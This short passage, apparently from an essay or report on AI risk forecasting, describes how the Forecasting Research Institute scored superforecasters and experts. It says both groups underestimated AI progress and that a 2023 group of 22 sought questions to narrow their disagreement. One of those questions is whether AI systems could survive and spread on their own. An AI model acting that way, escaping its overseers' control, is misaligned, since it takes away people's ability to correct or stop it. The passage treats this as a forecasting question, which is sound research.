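The participants' record so far doesn't show which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress. More questions will be settled by 2030, but the answers probably won't end the disagreement. The 22 people in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks looking for questions that could bring their views closer by then. They expected one of the best, about whether AI systems could survive and spread on their own, to close about a twentieth of the gap.
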